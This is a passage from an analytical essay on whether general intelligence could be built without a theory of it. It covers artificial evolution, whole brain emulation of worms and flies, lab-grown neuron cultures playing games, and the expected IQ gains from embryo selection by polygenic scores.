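### Artificial evolution

Children's biases come from evolution, a blind process that produced human-level intelligence without any theory of it. In *The Singularity* (2010), David Chalmers argued that people should therefore be able to build AGI, unless something prevents them, because they can also plan and learn from evolution's results.

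The argument provides little evidence about how hard it would be to repeat what evolution did. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that our existence is biased evidence. Suppose there are 10²² suitable planets. If intelligent life evolves on one in a thousand, it exists on 10¹⁹ planets. If it evolves on one in 10²⁰, it exists on about 100. In both cases, all intelligent observers will find that evolution succeeded on their own planet, so they can't infer from this whether it was easy or a rare accident.

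This conclusion depends on a disputed rule for reasoning about one's own existence. The self-indication assumption holds that a person should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, so anyone who accepts it should heavily favour the view that intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom therefore also looked for evidence from outside our own ancestry. Octopuses can solve puzzles and use tools, and their last common ancestor with us lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most a very simple nervous system. So evolution produced fairly sophisticated behaviour at least twice. That makes the early steps look less like luck, but not the last step, from clever animals to people.

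The cost would be enormous if engineers had to repeat the whole process. Ajeya Cotra estimated it in 2020 as part of a forecast of when AI would transform the economy. Nervous systems have existed for roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, and she took all of those alive at any moment to perform about 10²⁵ operations per second between them, most of it in tiny animals such as worms. Multiplying the two gives

10¹⁶ × 10²⁵ = 10⁴¹ operations

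The largest published estimate for training a single AI model is about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is 200 trillion times smaller than 10⁴¹. A good AI chip performs around 10¹² operations per joule. At that rate, 10⁴¹ operations would take 10²⁹ joules, or more than 100 million years of the world's current energy use.

That figure could be too low, because it covers only the computation in the animals' nervous systems and leaves out the computation needed to simulate their environment. It could also be far too high. Evolution selected for disease resistance and fast legs as well as intelligence, and it could go only as fast as animals matured. Engineers could select for intelligence directly and would not need to simulate most of the worms. Cotra used the estimate for a fallback that would take a very large amount of computation, in case methods that needed less failed.

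Gradient descent is one reason to hope that training will need less computation than evolution did. Evolution tests random changes, and each test shows only whether the result did better or worse. A gradient gives the best direction to change every weight at once. In a network with n weights, a small random step typically achieves only about 1/√n of the improvement of a gradient step of the same length, or roughly 1/30,000 for a billion weights. But a gradient requires an error that changes smoothly with the weights. Because evolution has no such requirement, it can alter a system's whole design or rewrite a computer program.

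Training and evolution can also work together. In 2025 DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to programs and an automatic test selects the best ones. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. This is artificial evolution with a trained model in place of random mutation, and it needs far fewer attempts than blind search would. Someone must still supply the automatic test, and nobody has a good one for general intelligence.

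### Programs that began to copy themselves

Experiments with self-copying programs are evidence against Landgrebe and Smith's claim that a logic system such as a computer lacks evolutionary character. In 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray wrote a short program that copied itself, and released it into a simulated computer, Tierra, where copying sometimes introduced errors. Soon shorter programs appeared that couldn't copy themselves but used their neighbours' copying instructions. Other programs then became resistant to these parasites. Ray had written the first self-copying program, but he hadn't planned either of these developments.

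Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues removed that starting point in *Computational Life* (2024). They generated about 130,000 strings of 64 random bytes each. At each step, the system joined two randomly chosen strings, ran them as a single program that could overwrite itself, and separated them again. The programs had no goal and were not scored. Almost nothing happened for a long time. Then, in about 40% of the runs, a string appeared that copied itself onto its partner, and its descendants soon took over. This could happen even without random mutation, because the programs changed one another.

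These programs make copies in the computer's memory, and the copies compete for a limited number of places. New kinds of element and interaction, which are what Landgrebe and Smith mean by evolutionary character, appeared inside a machine that follows fixed rules. Landgrebe and Smith could answer, as they did about the Game of Life, that a logic system can imitate a complex one without becoming one, but the copying here is not an imitation.

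None of these programs has come anywhere near intelligence. Tierra eventually stopped producing anything new, and in the later experiment the main achievement was copying a few dozen bytes. Nobody yet knows how to make artificial evolution keep producing more complex things for as long as natural evolution has.

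## Would copying a brain in software require a theory of intelligence?

Evolution has already produced general intelligence in the human brain, so engineers could try to copy a brain instead of repeating the search that led to it. An accurate enough software emulation of a competent adult's brain would be an AGI.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) argue in *Whole Brain Emulation* that people could copy a brain in software without understanding it as a whole. Copying it would require a database of the relevant facts about its parts, and the rules for how each part changes from moment to moment. Someone could know how a piece of cortex is wired and responds to signals without knowing why it is organised that way. Sandberg and Bostrom think people could learn all the details and still not see how those details produce intelligence.

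A programmer who writes an emulator for a 1980s games console is in a similar position. The emulator reproduces how the console's processor and memory respond to each instruction, so it can run the old games, including ones the programmer has never seen. The programmer doesn't have to model the electronics inside the chips either.

Brain emulation is a middle case in the dispute over whether building general intelligence requires a mathematical description of it. Emulation needs a lot of mathematics, but that mathematics describes neurons and synapses rather than intelligence.

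An emulation also differs from an imitation of someone's behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model might copy the person's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory they never wrote down, it would probably make one up. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

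### From a brain to a program

Researchers first record the activity of neurons in a living brain while the animal perceives and acts, and ideally also switch particular neurons on or off to see what changes. After the animal dies, they preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections.

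The next step is to give each neuron and synapse its parameters, such as how easily the neuron fires and how strongly the synapse acts. This is harder, because an electron microscope shows where a synapse is but reveals little about the molecules that determine what it does. Researchers can sometimes infer the missing facts. For the fruit fly, Nils Eckstein and colleagues trained a neural network to identify a neuron's chemical messenger from the images, and it was right for 94% of neurons. Expansion microscopy instead swells the tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can show its fine structure along with labels for particular proteins.

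Finally, researchers run the model and compare it with the animal. They can check its predictions against recordings they didn't use to build it, or connect it to a simulated body and watch what it does. Both comparisons are limited by what researchers can record. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution. The best recordings cover about 80% of the brain in young zebrafish and half of the neurons in a worm, and the usual methods are too slow to catch individual spikes, the brief electrical pulses most neurons use to signal.

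### A neuron in one equation

One of the simplest models of a spiking neuron is called leaky integrate-and-fire:

τ × dV/dt = (V₀ − V) + E

V is the voltage across the neuron's membrane, V₀ is the voltage it returns to at rest, and τ sets how slowly it returns. E is the combined input from other neurons, in millivolts. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V drops back to V₀. The spike then raises or lowers the voltage of each neuron that receives it.

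Suppose the resting voltage is −52 millivolts, the threshold is −45 and τ is 20 milliseconds. With a steady push of 10 millivolts, the voltage after t milliseconds is

V = −52 + 10 × (1 − e^(−t/20))

which reaches −45 after about 24 milliseconds, so the neuron fires about 41 times a second. A push of 14 millivolts makes it fire about 72 times a second. With a push of only 6, the voltage levels off at −46 and the neuron never fires.

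The equation treats the neuron as a single point, although a real neuron has branches that can process signals separately. It also leaves out gap junctions (direct electrical connections between cells), glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and neuromodulators (chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond). Partly because of these chemicals, a hungry fly and a well-fed one can react differently to sugar even if they have the same wiring.

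The basic model doesn't learn either, because its connections never change. An emulation of a person with fixed connections might answer questions sensibly for a while, but it couldn't learn a new job, so it wouldn't meet the definition of AGI used here. Modellers can add rules for how synapses strengthen or weaken, but they have to find the right ones.

These omissions matter more for some neurons than for others. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* describes an even simpler model, in which a neuron adds up weighted inputs from other neurons. This model approximates many neurons well but fails badly for some. In 2021 David Beniaguev and colleagues needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to reproduce the responses of a detailed model of one cortical neuron.

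### What the worm and the fly have shown

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of its wiring in 1986. Decades later, scientists still could not fully model its behaviour, as an anonymous reviewer of Landgrebe and Smith's book complained in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023). Models can now reproduce some of the worm's behaviours in a simulated body, but not all of them.

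One reason is that the map leaves out too much. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues at Princeton activated the worm's neurons one at a time with light and recorded how the others responded. The responses often differed from predictions based on the wiring. Some signals travelled by chemicals released outside the synapses, and the map doesn't show those signals.

Research on the fruit fly has been more encouraging. In 2024 Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues published a connectome of an adult female's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a model of more than 125,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. They gave every neuron the same threshold and every synapse the same strength, so a connection with 20 synapses was 20 times as strong as a connection with one. They used the inferred chemical messenger to decide whether each connection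 excited or inhibited the receiving neuron.

Shiu and colleagues then stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and recorded which others became active. This correctly identified neurons that respond to taste and that a fly needs to begin feeding. The researchers also used the model to predict which neurons would trigger feeding movements, and tested those predictions by activating the neurons in living flies. They published the results in *Nature*. A wiring map can therefore predict how some circuits behave, even with a crude model of each neuron.

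These successes concern short reactions to taste and touch. The 2024 model had no body, although Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix* reports that it predicted the simulated fly's motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. The model also did not simulate hunger, and its neurons did not fire until someone stimulated them.

Janne Lappalainen and colleagues filled in the missing parameters in another way. They took the wiring of the fly's motion-detecting visual circuits and trained the unknown connection strengths until the network could detect motion in films. The trained network then predicted how neurons of many types respond in real flies, though it hadn't been fitted to recordings of those neurons. But the researchers had to know or guess what the circuit was for. Knowing a circuit's purpose is much less than having a theory of intelligence, but it is more than knowing the wiring,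 and nobody could specify the purpose of most of the human cortex as precisely.

The best data for mammals cover a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2% of its brain. The MICrONS project described them in *Nature* in 2025. Researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched films, then sliced and imaged the same tissue. It contained about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, though people have corrected the tracing of only a small fraction of the neurons. The data are valuable because the activity and the wiring come from the same animal.

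### Has anyone uploaded a fly?

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems, where Shiu is a senior scientist, announced what it called the first whole-brain emulation to produce several behaviours in a body. Its video shows a virtual fly walking, rubbing its front legs together and drinking. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* notes that the brain model was essentially the one from 2024. The link to the body was new, and Eon hadn't released it at the time.

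DigitalToo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026) describes how the link works. Every 15 milliseconds, software converts events such as contact with food into currents in the model's sensory neurons. It then reads the activity of a few output neurons. Two types control turning, another sets walking speed, and another extends the mouthparts. These are general commands. Something else has to coordinate the legs because the 2024 map doesn't include the nerve cord, which does this in a real fly.

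A simulated animal's lifelike walk is weak evidence that its brain model is accurate. *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026), a reviewed preprint in *eLife*, connected a worm's connectome to a simulated fly body. It trained an artificial network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs, and the simulated fly walked very realistically. Worms have no legs, so the walk came from the trained network, not from the worm's wiring.

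Later in 2026, after the release of a male fly's connectome that includes the nerve cord, people posted videos of fly brains playing video games and trading cryptocurrency. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for the code behind these demonstrations and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations he could check did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber demonstration said it was overtrained on one track and didn't work on others.

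### From a fly to a person

Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years of its March announcement and eventually a human brain. The table shows how much larger those tasks are.

| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human | Human compared with fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion | 600,000 times |
| Synapses | 50 million | about 260 billion | about 100 trillion | 2 million times |
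| Imaging data | about 100 terabytes | 1 million terabytes | 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes | over 20 million times |
| Operations per second | 40 to 560 billion | 20 to 280 trillion | 26 to 340 quadrillion | 600,000 times |
| Memory to run it | 2 to 4 gigabytes | 1 to 2 terabytes | 1,300 to 2,600 terabytes | 600,000 times |

The mouse's synapse count is extrapolated from the mapped cubic millimetre, assuming the whole brain is equally dense in synapses. The last two rows use Zanichelli and colleagues' estimates for simple models of mouse neurons, 0.3 to 4 million operations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron. Applying these estimates to all three species gives only rough figures, since a fly's neurons have fewer synapses than a mouse's.

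On these figures, running an emulation of a human brain looks feasible. About 4,500 to 9,000 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chips, with 288 gigabytes of memory each, could hold the model, and the largest AI data centres have far more. Passing signals between the chips quickly enough would be a problem. Another problem would arise if the model needed more detail. If each neuron required a thousand times as much computation, the total would reach 26 to 340 quintillion operations per second.

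Getting the map is harder. The largest piece of human brain imaged so far at the level of synapses is also about a cubic millimetre. Researchers identified about 16,000 neurons in it and have fully checked 104 of them. A whole human brain has roughly 1.4 million times the volume. Tracing a neuron cost an estimated $16,500 for the original worm map and about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. If the cost per neuron fell by the same factor again, a human brain would cost about $52 billion, but mammalian neurons are bigger and harder to trace than those of a young fish.

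Recording the activity of a whole human brain may stay out of reach for much longer than imaging its structure, because researchers can image a dead brain over years, but a living brain has to survive the recording. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want researchers to learn in small animals how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its behaviour, and then apply those rules to larger brains. That would require a model that predicts how neurons behave, but still not a theory that explains intelligence.

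### How much detail is enough?

Sandberg and Bostrom define an emulation as a model that contains all the relevant properties of the original. They consider it crucial to identify which properties are relevant, and they treat this as a question to answer by experiment. The connections and a few numbers for each neuron might be enough, or an emulation might have to track individual molecules.

Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who took part in the workshop behind their report, criticized it in MIRI's *Randal A. Koene on whole brain emulation* (2014). He said the report dealt almost entirely with scanning structure and neglected system identification, which means working out how an unknown system turns inputs into outputs. Without that, nobody can tell which details matter. The worm is evidence for his view, since its complete wiring map has been available for decades and hasn't been enough to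 emulate it.

Another common criticism is that emulation becomes much harder if the details inside neurons matter. In *J. Phil. Critique of Ems* on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson answers that every discussion of emulation he has seen in over thirty years has considered how much of that detail a scan would need to capture. Needing more detail would make emulation more expensive and delay it, but doesn't show that it is impossible.

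Landgrebe and Smith think no level of modelling is enough to emulate a brain. Section 9.1 of their book replies to David Chalmers, who argued that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it, and that the emulation will be an AGI. Hawley (2022) reports in *WHiP-The Philosophers* that they answer that nobody can emulate even an archaeum, a single-celled organism in which more than 100,000 biomolecules interact and change, though people may predict some of its behaviour. They suggest that if a single cell can't be modelled mathematically, a brain with billions of cells certainly can't be.

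That doesn't follow, because a larger system can be easier to model for a given purpose than the parts it contains. Engineers predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley wrote equations for a squid's nerve fibre that used the average behaviour of its membrane and left out most of the cell's chemistry. From these they calculated that an impulse would travel at 18.8 metres per second, and the measured speed was 21.2. Shiu's model of the fly leaves out far more and still predicts which neurons take part in feeding.

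Landgrebe and Smith also require more than emulation needs when they call for a model that predicts the whole system (premise B1). Emulation as Sandberg and Bostrom describe it requires good models of the parts, which researchers would run together to find out what the whole does.

But small errors in the parts could grow. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that three neurons are enough to produce chaos, so a copy would eventually diverge from the original. They answer that brains work despite being noisy. If a neuron fires 8 to 12 times whenever an animal sees a certain picture, a model neuron that fires 9 or 11 times is within the normal range. An emulation whose errors are smaller than this noise would do something the original brain could have done, even if the original did something else.

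In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, Simon adds that artificial networks are just as hard to mimic without knowing their exact parameters. A slightly stronger connection can change a few decisions and everything that follows. As with his hurricanes, this is a problem only for copying an individual. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport reports his colleague Stuart Shapiro's remark that human intelligence covers a range, and an AGI only has to fall within it. An emulation that drifted from its original could still fall within that range. One with systematic errors might not, since the errors could add up to something more like a seizure than a different opinion.

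### An experiment that could settle it

The worm is the best subject for a test because it is small enough for researchers to measure almost everything. They would record as many of one worm's neurons as they could, activate and silence them in turn, and then map the same worm's connections and molecules. They would use these data to build a series of models, starting with only the wiring and then adding chemical messengers, neuromodulators, learning rules and finally glia. Before seeing the results, they would predict how other worms of the same strain respond to new smells, the loss of particular neurons and training.

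The researchers would compare each model's errors with the difference between real worms, or between two trials with the same worm. Sandberg and Bostrom's view implies that at some level of detail, the errors will be no larger than that difference. On Landgrebe and Smith's view, the errors will stay larger however much detail the researchers add. The researchers would also have to run each model with scrambled wiring and the same training. If the scrambled version did equally well, the success would come from the training, as it did in the digital sphinx.

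A success would refute the claim that nobody can adequately model any living thing, although scanning a human brain would still be far harder. A failure would be less decisive, because supporters of emulation could always say that the models needed more detail. To prevent this, they would have to say in advance how much detail they expect to be enough. Sandberg and Bostrom accept a similar rule from the computer scientist Nick Szabo, that anyone who proposes an untested technology should list its uncertain assumptions and the experiments that could prove them wrong.

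## Could living tissue or altered organisms reach general intelligence without a mathematical description?

Emulating a brain in software requires a model of every part that matters. People who grow neural tissue, or who alter an animal or a human embryo, can work without first describing how the brain produces thought, because living neurons already behave like neurons.

Schulz and Hastings use this possibility to argue against the conclusion that AGI is impossible. They grant Landgrebe and Smith's case against digital computers. But they think the case against every future machine assumes that engineers intend all of a machine's outputs and can predict them with a mathematical model. They argue that an artefact might meet neither condition.

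Schulz and Hastings illustrate this with a thought experiment. Long before the Earth formed, a civilisation of inorganic beings masters carbon chemistry and builds simple cells that copy themselves. Some of the cells drift through space in frozen matter, reach the Earth and evolve into us. If that had happened, we would be the descendants of manufactured objects, and machines would already rule the world. Schulz and Hastings consider the story highly improbable. They also mention a less exotic route through self-replicating machines, proposed by space engineers, that would 3-D print their own parts. The engineers regard evolution in such machines as a risk to prevent, which implies they think it could happen.

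In their 2024 reply, Landgrebe and Smith denied making the assumption and accepted that having children creates intelligence without mathematics. They argued that engineers always build a machine from a model with a constant phase space (the set of all states a system can be in). An evolving population has no constant phase space, because new kinds of part keep appearing. They concluded that no engineered device could evolve or run any other complex process. They also denied that any biological method could produce superintelligence (intelligence far above the human level).

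This reply works for machines that engineers build from a blueprint, but not for a culture of neurons. Laboratory staff grow the culture to a plan and for a purpose, so it is an artefact by Schulz and Hastings's definition. It also lives on energy from outside and keeps changing its own connections, so it is a complex system by Landgrebe and Smith's. People can therefore engineer artefacts that run complex processes, unless "engineered" means "built from a predictive model". In that case, the claim that they cannot is true by definition, and it leaves open how intelligent a grown thing could become.

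### Is a grown mind artificial?

Schulz and Hastings define a machine as an artefact or something that has evolved from one. By this definition, if biologists discovered that humans evolved from an artefact, all humans would be machines, but their abilities would not have changed. Whether something is artificial depends on its history, which doesn't determine what it can do.

A dish of neurons that could handle the human range of problems would be an AGI in the sense used here, because people made it. A child whose parents chose one embryo out of ten is harder to classify, because the parents selected the genome but nobody wrote it. The classification doesn't change the child's mind, and it matters less than other differences between a child and a program. An engineer can copy a program in minutes but can't copy a brain, and a child has rights that a program does not.

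### How neurons in a dish play Pong

Researchers usually grow neuron cultures on a multielectrode array, a chip covered with tiny electrodes. An electrode can deliver a pulse that makes nearby neurons fire, and it can detect the pulses they produce. Researchers connected such cultures to simulated bodies long before DishBrain. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* describes an "animat", a simulated animal controlled by a culture, and a later culture that learned to keep a simulated aircraft level.

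Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022, *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*) connected cultures of neurons to a version of Pong with one paddle. Each culture contained about 800,000 cells from mouse embryos or about a million cells grown from human stem cells. Eight electrodes signaled the ball's position through which electrode was active and how fast it pulsed, from 4 to 40 times a second. Activity in one region of each culture moved the paddle up, and activity in another moved it down.

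When the paddle hit the ball, all the electrodes delivered the same brief burst as feedback. When it missed, the culture received four seconds of random stimulation and the ball restarted in a random direction.

The researchers compared the first 5 minutes of each session with the next 15. They ran 101 sessions with mouse cells and 138 with human cells. They also ran 160 control sessions, in which the paddle followed an array without cells, a living culture that received no information about the ball, or random noise from a computer. Only the cultures that received information about the ball improved (t = 6.15 for mouse cells and t = 10.44 for human cells). If these t values come from comparing the two periods within each session, dividing them by the square root of the number of sessions gives average gains of about 0.6 and 0.9 standard deviations.

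Those are respectable effects, but they came from only 9 mouse cultures and 11 human ones, so the sessions were not independent. The standard of play was also low. A "long rally" meant more than three hits in a row, and by the end human cultures had significantly more long rallies than the computer noise, but not significantly more than the array without cells. Over several days of testing, the cultures did not seem to retain what they had learned from one session to the next.

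A second experiment showed that the feedback mattered. After a miss, some cultures received the usual stimulation, some received silence, and for others the ball simply bounced back. Only the first group improved over time.

Kagan and colleagues chose this feedback because of a mathematical theory, the free energy principle. According to this principle, any system that keeps itself separate from its surroundings will act to make its sensations less surprising, so a culture should learn to avoid whatever brings on random noise. The researchers call their results supportive rather than conclusive. They also offer a simpler explanation, in which regular bursts strengthen the connections that were just active and random ones disrupt them. Someone who had never heard of the principle could have found the same scheme by trial and error.

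### What the critics objected to

The critics objected to the words used to describe the results, but few disputed that the neurons had changed their activity. *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), a letter signed by thirty researchers, described a widespread negative reaction among scientists and explained the reasons for it. Kagan and colleagues had defined sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, a much weaker meaning than most readers give the word. The neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones, in comments for the Science Media Centre (2022), called the results simple circuit responses and said they were no surprise.

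The NESS (2022) questioned whether the cells were playing Pong. The culture received pulses and sent pulses back, and a programmer could have displayed the same exchange as hundreds of other games. That is true, and it limits what the experiment shows about general intelligence. The culture had a link between two patterns of pulses, which its makers had picked out as useful, whereas a person who plays Pong knows what a ball is and could explain the game.

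### What has happened since

In 2023 Lena Smirnova, Thomas Hartung and colleagues proposed a research programme they called organoid intelligence. They wanted to replace flat cultures with brain organoids because organoids grow in three dimensions. They also wanted to enlarge the organoids from about 50,000 cells to 10 million and surround them with electrodes. *Beyond Silicon* (2026) ranks organoids closest in structure to the human cortex among the living materials it surveys, which include engineered bacteria and slime mould.

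Industry kept using flat cultures. In 2025 the Australian company Cortical Labs, which had made DishBrain, began selling the CL1, a box containing human neurons, their life support and 59 electrodes. Jacobs reports in *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* that the company shipped its first 115 units that year. The cells have since played Doom, a 1993 shooting game. Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs said they play like a beginner who has never seen a computer, according to Lidovky.cz's *Lidské mozkové buňky ve zkumavce se naučily slavnou videohru Doom*.

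The most careful test so far is by Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, from Cortical Labs and Honda. They describe the whole system in one line:

y = d(b(e(x)))

Here x is the information the computer sends to the culture, e turns it into electrical pulses, b is whatever the neurons do with the pulses, and d turns the neurons' response into an action, y. The researchers wrote e and d, so the formula describes those steps exactly. They have no equation for b, which changes as the neurons learn from experience.

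The cultures had to find food on a 6 × 6 grid. Each received one of three signals, depending on whether the smell was strongest on the left, straight ahead, or to the right or behind, and could turn left, turn right or move forward. The researchers tried 1,296 ways of encoding the signals on 26 cultures over about 4,000 hours. Twelve encodings led to consistent learning. The best cultures scored 3.6 to 5.6 times as high as recordings of spontaneous activity. The learning came from the neurons, since it disappeared when the researchers used an array without cells or scrambled which region controlled which action.

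The cultures also scored 1.18 and 1.25 times as much as a deep Q-network, the kind of program that learned to play Atari games. But the cultures and the network had only 150 steps to learn, and deep Q-networks normally train for millions. A simple program could also solve the task without learning, by turning the agent towards the smell and otherwise moving it forward. Zhou and colleagues chose an easy task so they could study the encoding, and they don't know whether the method will extend to more complex ones.

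Organoids have learned too. Ash Robbins and colleagues in California connected mouse organoids to a simulated cart that must keep moving to balance a pole standing on it. Jacobs describes in *Lab-grown brain tissue successfully solves a classic AI training problem* how an algorithm chose which neurons to stimulate whenever recent attempts had gone worse than average. With this training, the organoids reached a good standard in 46% of test cycles, more than ten times the rate with random stimulation or none. The improvement disappeared after about 45 minutes without practice.

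In other recent demonstrations, software did the learning. Researchers at the University of Bristol converted touch readings from Braille letters into pulses and sent them to organoids of around 10,000 cells. New Atlas' *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs* notes that nobody had taught the organoids anything. A program identified the letter from their responses, and was right 61% of the time with one organoid and 83% of the time with three.

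That arrangement resembles reservoir computing, in which a network turns signals into complicated patterns and engineers train only the software that reads them. Technology Networks' *Researchers Train Living Brain Cells To Perform a Pattern Learning Task* describes a Japanese team that used this method with rat neurons to produce smooth and chaotic waves. A team in Nebraska used it to play the racing game Mario Kart after a few minutes of training. Al Bayan's *خلايا دماغية للإيجار.. هل تستأجر الشركات عقلك مستقبلاً؟* reports an unpublished finding that the neurons could still play after training on other tasks. Earlier cultures forgot quickly, so this would be important if the memory were in the neurons, but it may be in the software if that was all the team trained.

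In November 2026, Cortical Labs showed a robot dog that a neuron chip had steered to a goal on a simple map, according to CNews' *Создан робот на основе искусственных человеческих нейронов* (2026). Although the chip controlled a robot rather than a paddle, the task was still to reach a target using a few possible moves.

### Why the tissue stays small

The largest installation is a rack of 20 CL1 units in Singapore. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) reports that it has 16 million neurons, or 800,000 per unit. TechSpot's *That Doom-running, human brain cell-powered computer is headed for data centers* reports about 200,000 per unit, or about 4 million for the rack. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, and matching that number would take about 5,400 racks at the higher figure or 21,500 at the lower. Even that many neurons would not be enough for general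 intelligence, since an African elephant has about three times as many as a person, most of them in the cerebellum.

Organoids can't keep growing larger because they have no blood supply. Oxygen diffuses only a few tenths of a millimetre into living tissue, so cells in the middle of a large organoid die. One remedy is to pump fluid through channels in the surrounding chip. Solé and colleagues note that organoids tend to stay shapeless in uniform surroundings, while brain organoids under a controlled flow form layers like those of the cortex. The engineer supplies the flow and the walls but doesn't design the layers. Another remedy is to use an animal's blood supply. In 2022 Omer Revah, Sergiu Pașca and colleagues at Stanford transplanted human organoids into the brains of newborn rats. Blood vessels grew into the organoids, which grew to fill about a third of one side of the brain.

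Time is another limit. Neurons grown from stem cells take about 90 days to mature, and a CL1 keeps them alive for up to six months, an age at which most human infants can't yet crawl.

The cells also receive very little information. In Zhou and colleagues' best settings, one exchange with the grid takes 2 to 4 seconds and the feedback takes twice as long, for a total of 6 to 12 seconds. Over a six-month life, a culture that did nothing else would complete at most 2.6 million exchanges. Each carries one of three signals, or about 1.6 bits, so the total is half a megabyte, about as much as the text of one novel. By comparison, each of a person's optic nerves has roughly a million fibres. More electrodes and richer signals would help, but the 1,296 trials show how hard it is to find a code that neurons can use even for left, right and ahead.

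Finally, nobody knows what feedback would teach cultured neurons to reason. Random noise works as a penalty for missing a ball because a computer can detect the miss. Detecting a bad argument would require some other criterion. A growing brain learns through hunger, pain, curiosity and the company of other people, none of which neurons in a dish have.

Cortical Labs and others emphasise how little energy neurons use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but a CL1 uses about 25 watts to keep at most 800,000 neurons alive and connected, over 100,000 times as much per neuron. Larger cultures could share the pumps and electronics, so the ratio should improve. IO+ noted that nobody had published benchmarks for comparing the rack with ordinary servers.

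None of these limits comes from mathematics, and none is clearly permanent. Solé and colleagues map natural, artificial and hybrid systems by their complexity and find large empty regions. They interpret these regions as designs that neither evolution nor engineers have tried yet, and warn against assuming that such designs are impossible. But the empty regions aren't evidence that such designs are possible, either.

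### Choosing an embryo

Altering people starts with general intelligence that already works, since an ordinary child can handle the human range of problems without being made more intelligent. The open question is whether alteration could take that intelligence much further.

Embryo selection is the version closest to use. In fertility treatment, doctors often have several embryos from the same parents. A laboratory can read the DNA of each from a few cells and calculate a polygenic score:

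score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + …

Each x is the number of copies (0, 1 or 2) of a genetic variant that the embryo has. Each β is the average difference that one copy makes to the trait, which researchers estimate by comparing the DNA and test results of a very large group of people. A score for intelligence adds up thousands of these tiny effects, and calculating it requires no knowledge of what any variant does in the brain.

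If the parents pick the embryo with the highest score, the expected gain over picking one at random is

gain = 15 × √(R²/2) × m(n)

IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points by design. R² is the share of the variation in IQ across the population that the score predicts. The formula halves R² because siblings share much of their DNA, so their scores vary only about half as much as strangers' scores. The last term, m(n), is the expected highest value among n random draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. For ten draws it is 1.54.

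With ten embryos and a score that predicts a tenth of the variation (R² = 0.1), the gain is

15 × √0.05 × 1.54 = 15 × 0.224 × 1.54 ≈ 5.2 points

| Number of embryos | m(n) | Gain if R² = 0.04 | Gain if R² = 0.1 | Gain if R² = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.3 | 5.2 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.3 | 8.4 | 18.8 |

Extra embryos soon add little. Increasing the number from ten to a hundred raises the gain by about 60%, and couples rarely have even ten healthy ones.

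In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated that selecting the best of ten embryos would gain 11.5 points. They anticipated much better scores, with assumptions equivalent to R² = 0.5. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated a gain of about 2.5 points with the scores available then, which is what the formula gives for five embryos and R² of about 0.04. They also checked scores for height in large families with grown children. In most of the families, the child with the highest score was not the tallest.

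Scores have improved since. In 2022 Aysu Okbay and colleagues used data from three million people to build one that predicts 12 to 16% of the variation in years of schooling, which is related to intelligence but distinct from it. In 2024 *The Guardian* reported that the company Heliospect Genomics was telling customers that choosing the best of ten embryos would add more than six IQ points. By the formula, that gain would require a score with an R² of about 0.135, which is plausible in theory.

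The real gain is probably lower. Scores for intelligence and education predict differences between strangers better than differences between siblings, because they partly reflect the homes people grew up in. If a variant's effect among siblings is two-thirds of its apparent effect, the 5.2 points become 3.4. The scores also work less well for people without European ancestry, because most of the volunteers had European ancestors. And if the chosen embryo fails to implant, as often happens, the parents have to use the next-best one. A gain of three to five points is smaller than the usual difference between two siblings.

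### Selecting again and again

Larger gains would need many rounds of selection. Shulman and Bostrom considered doing this in cell culture. A laboratory would pick the best embryo, take stem cells from it, turn them into eggs and sperm, combine them with those from other selected embryos, and repeat. A human generation would then take months instead of decades. They estimated the gain at less than 65 IQ points after five rounds and less than 130 after ten.

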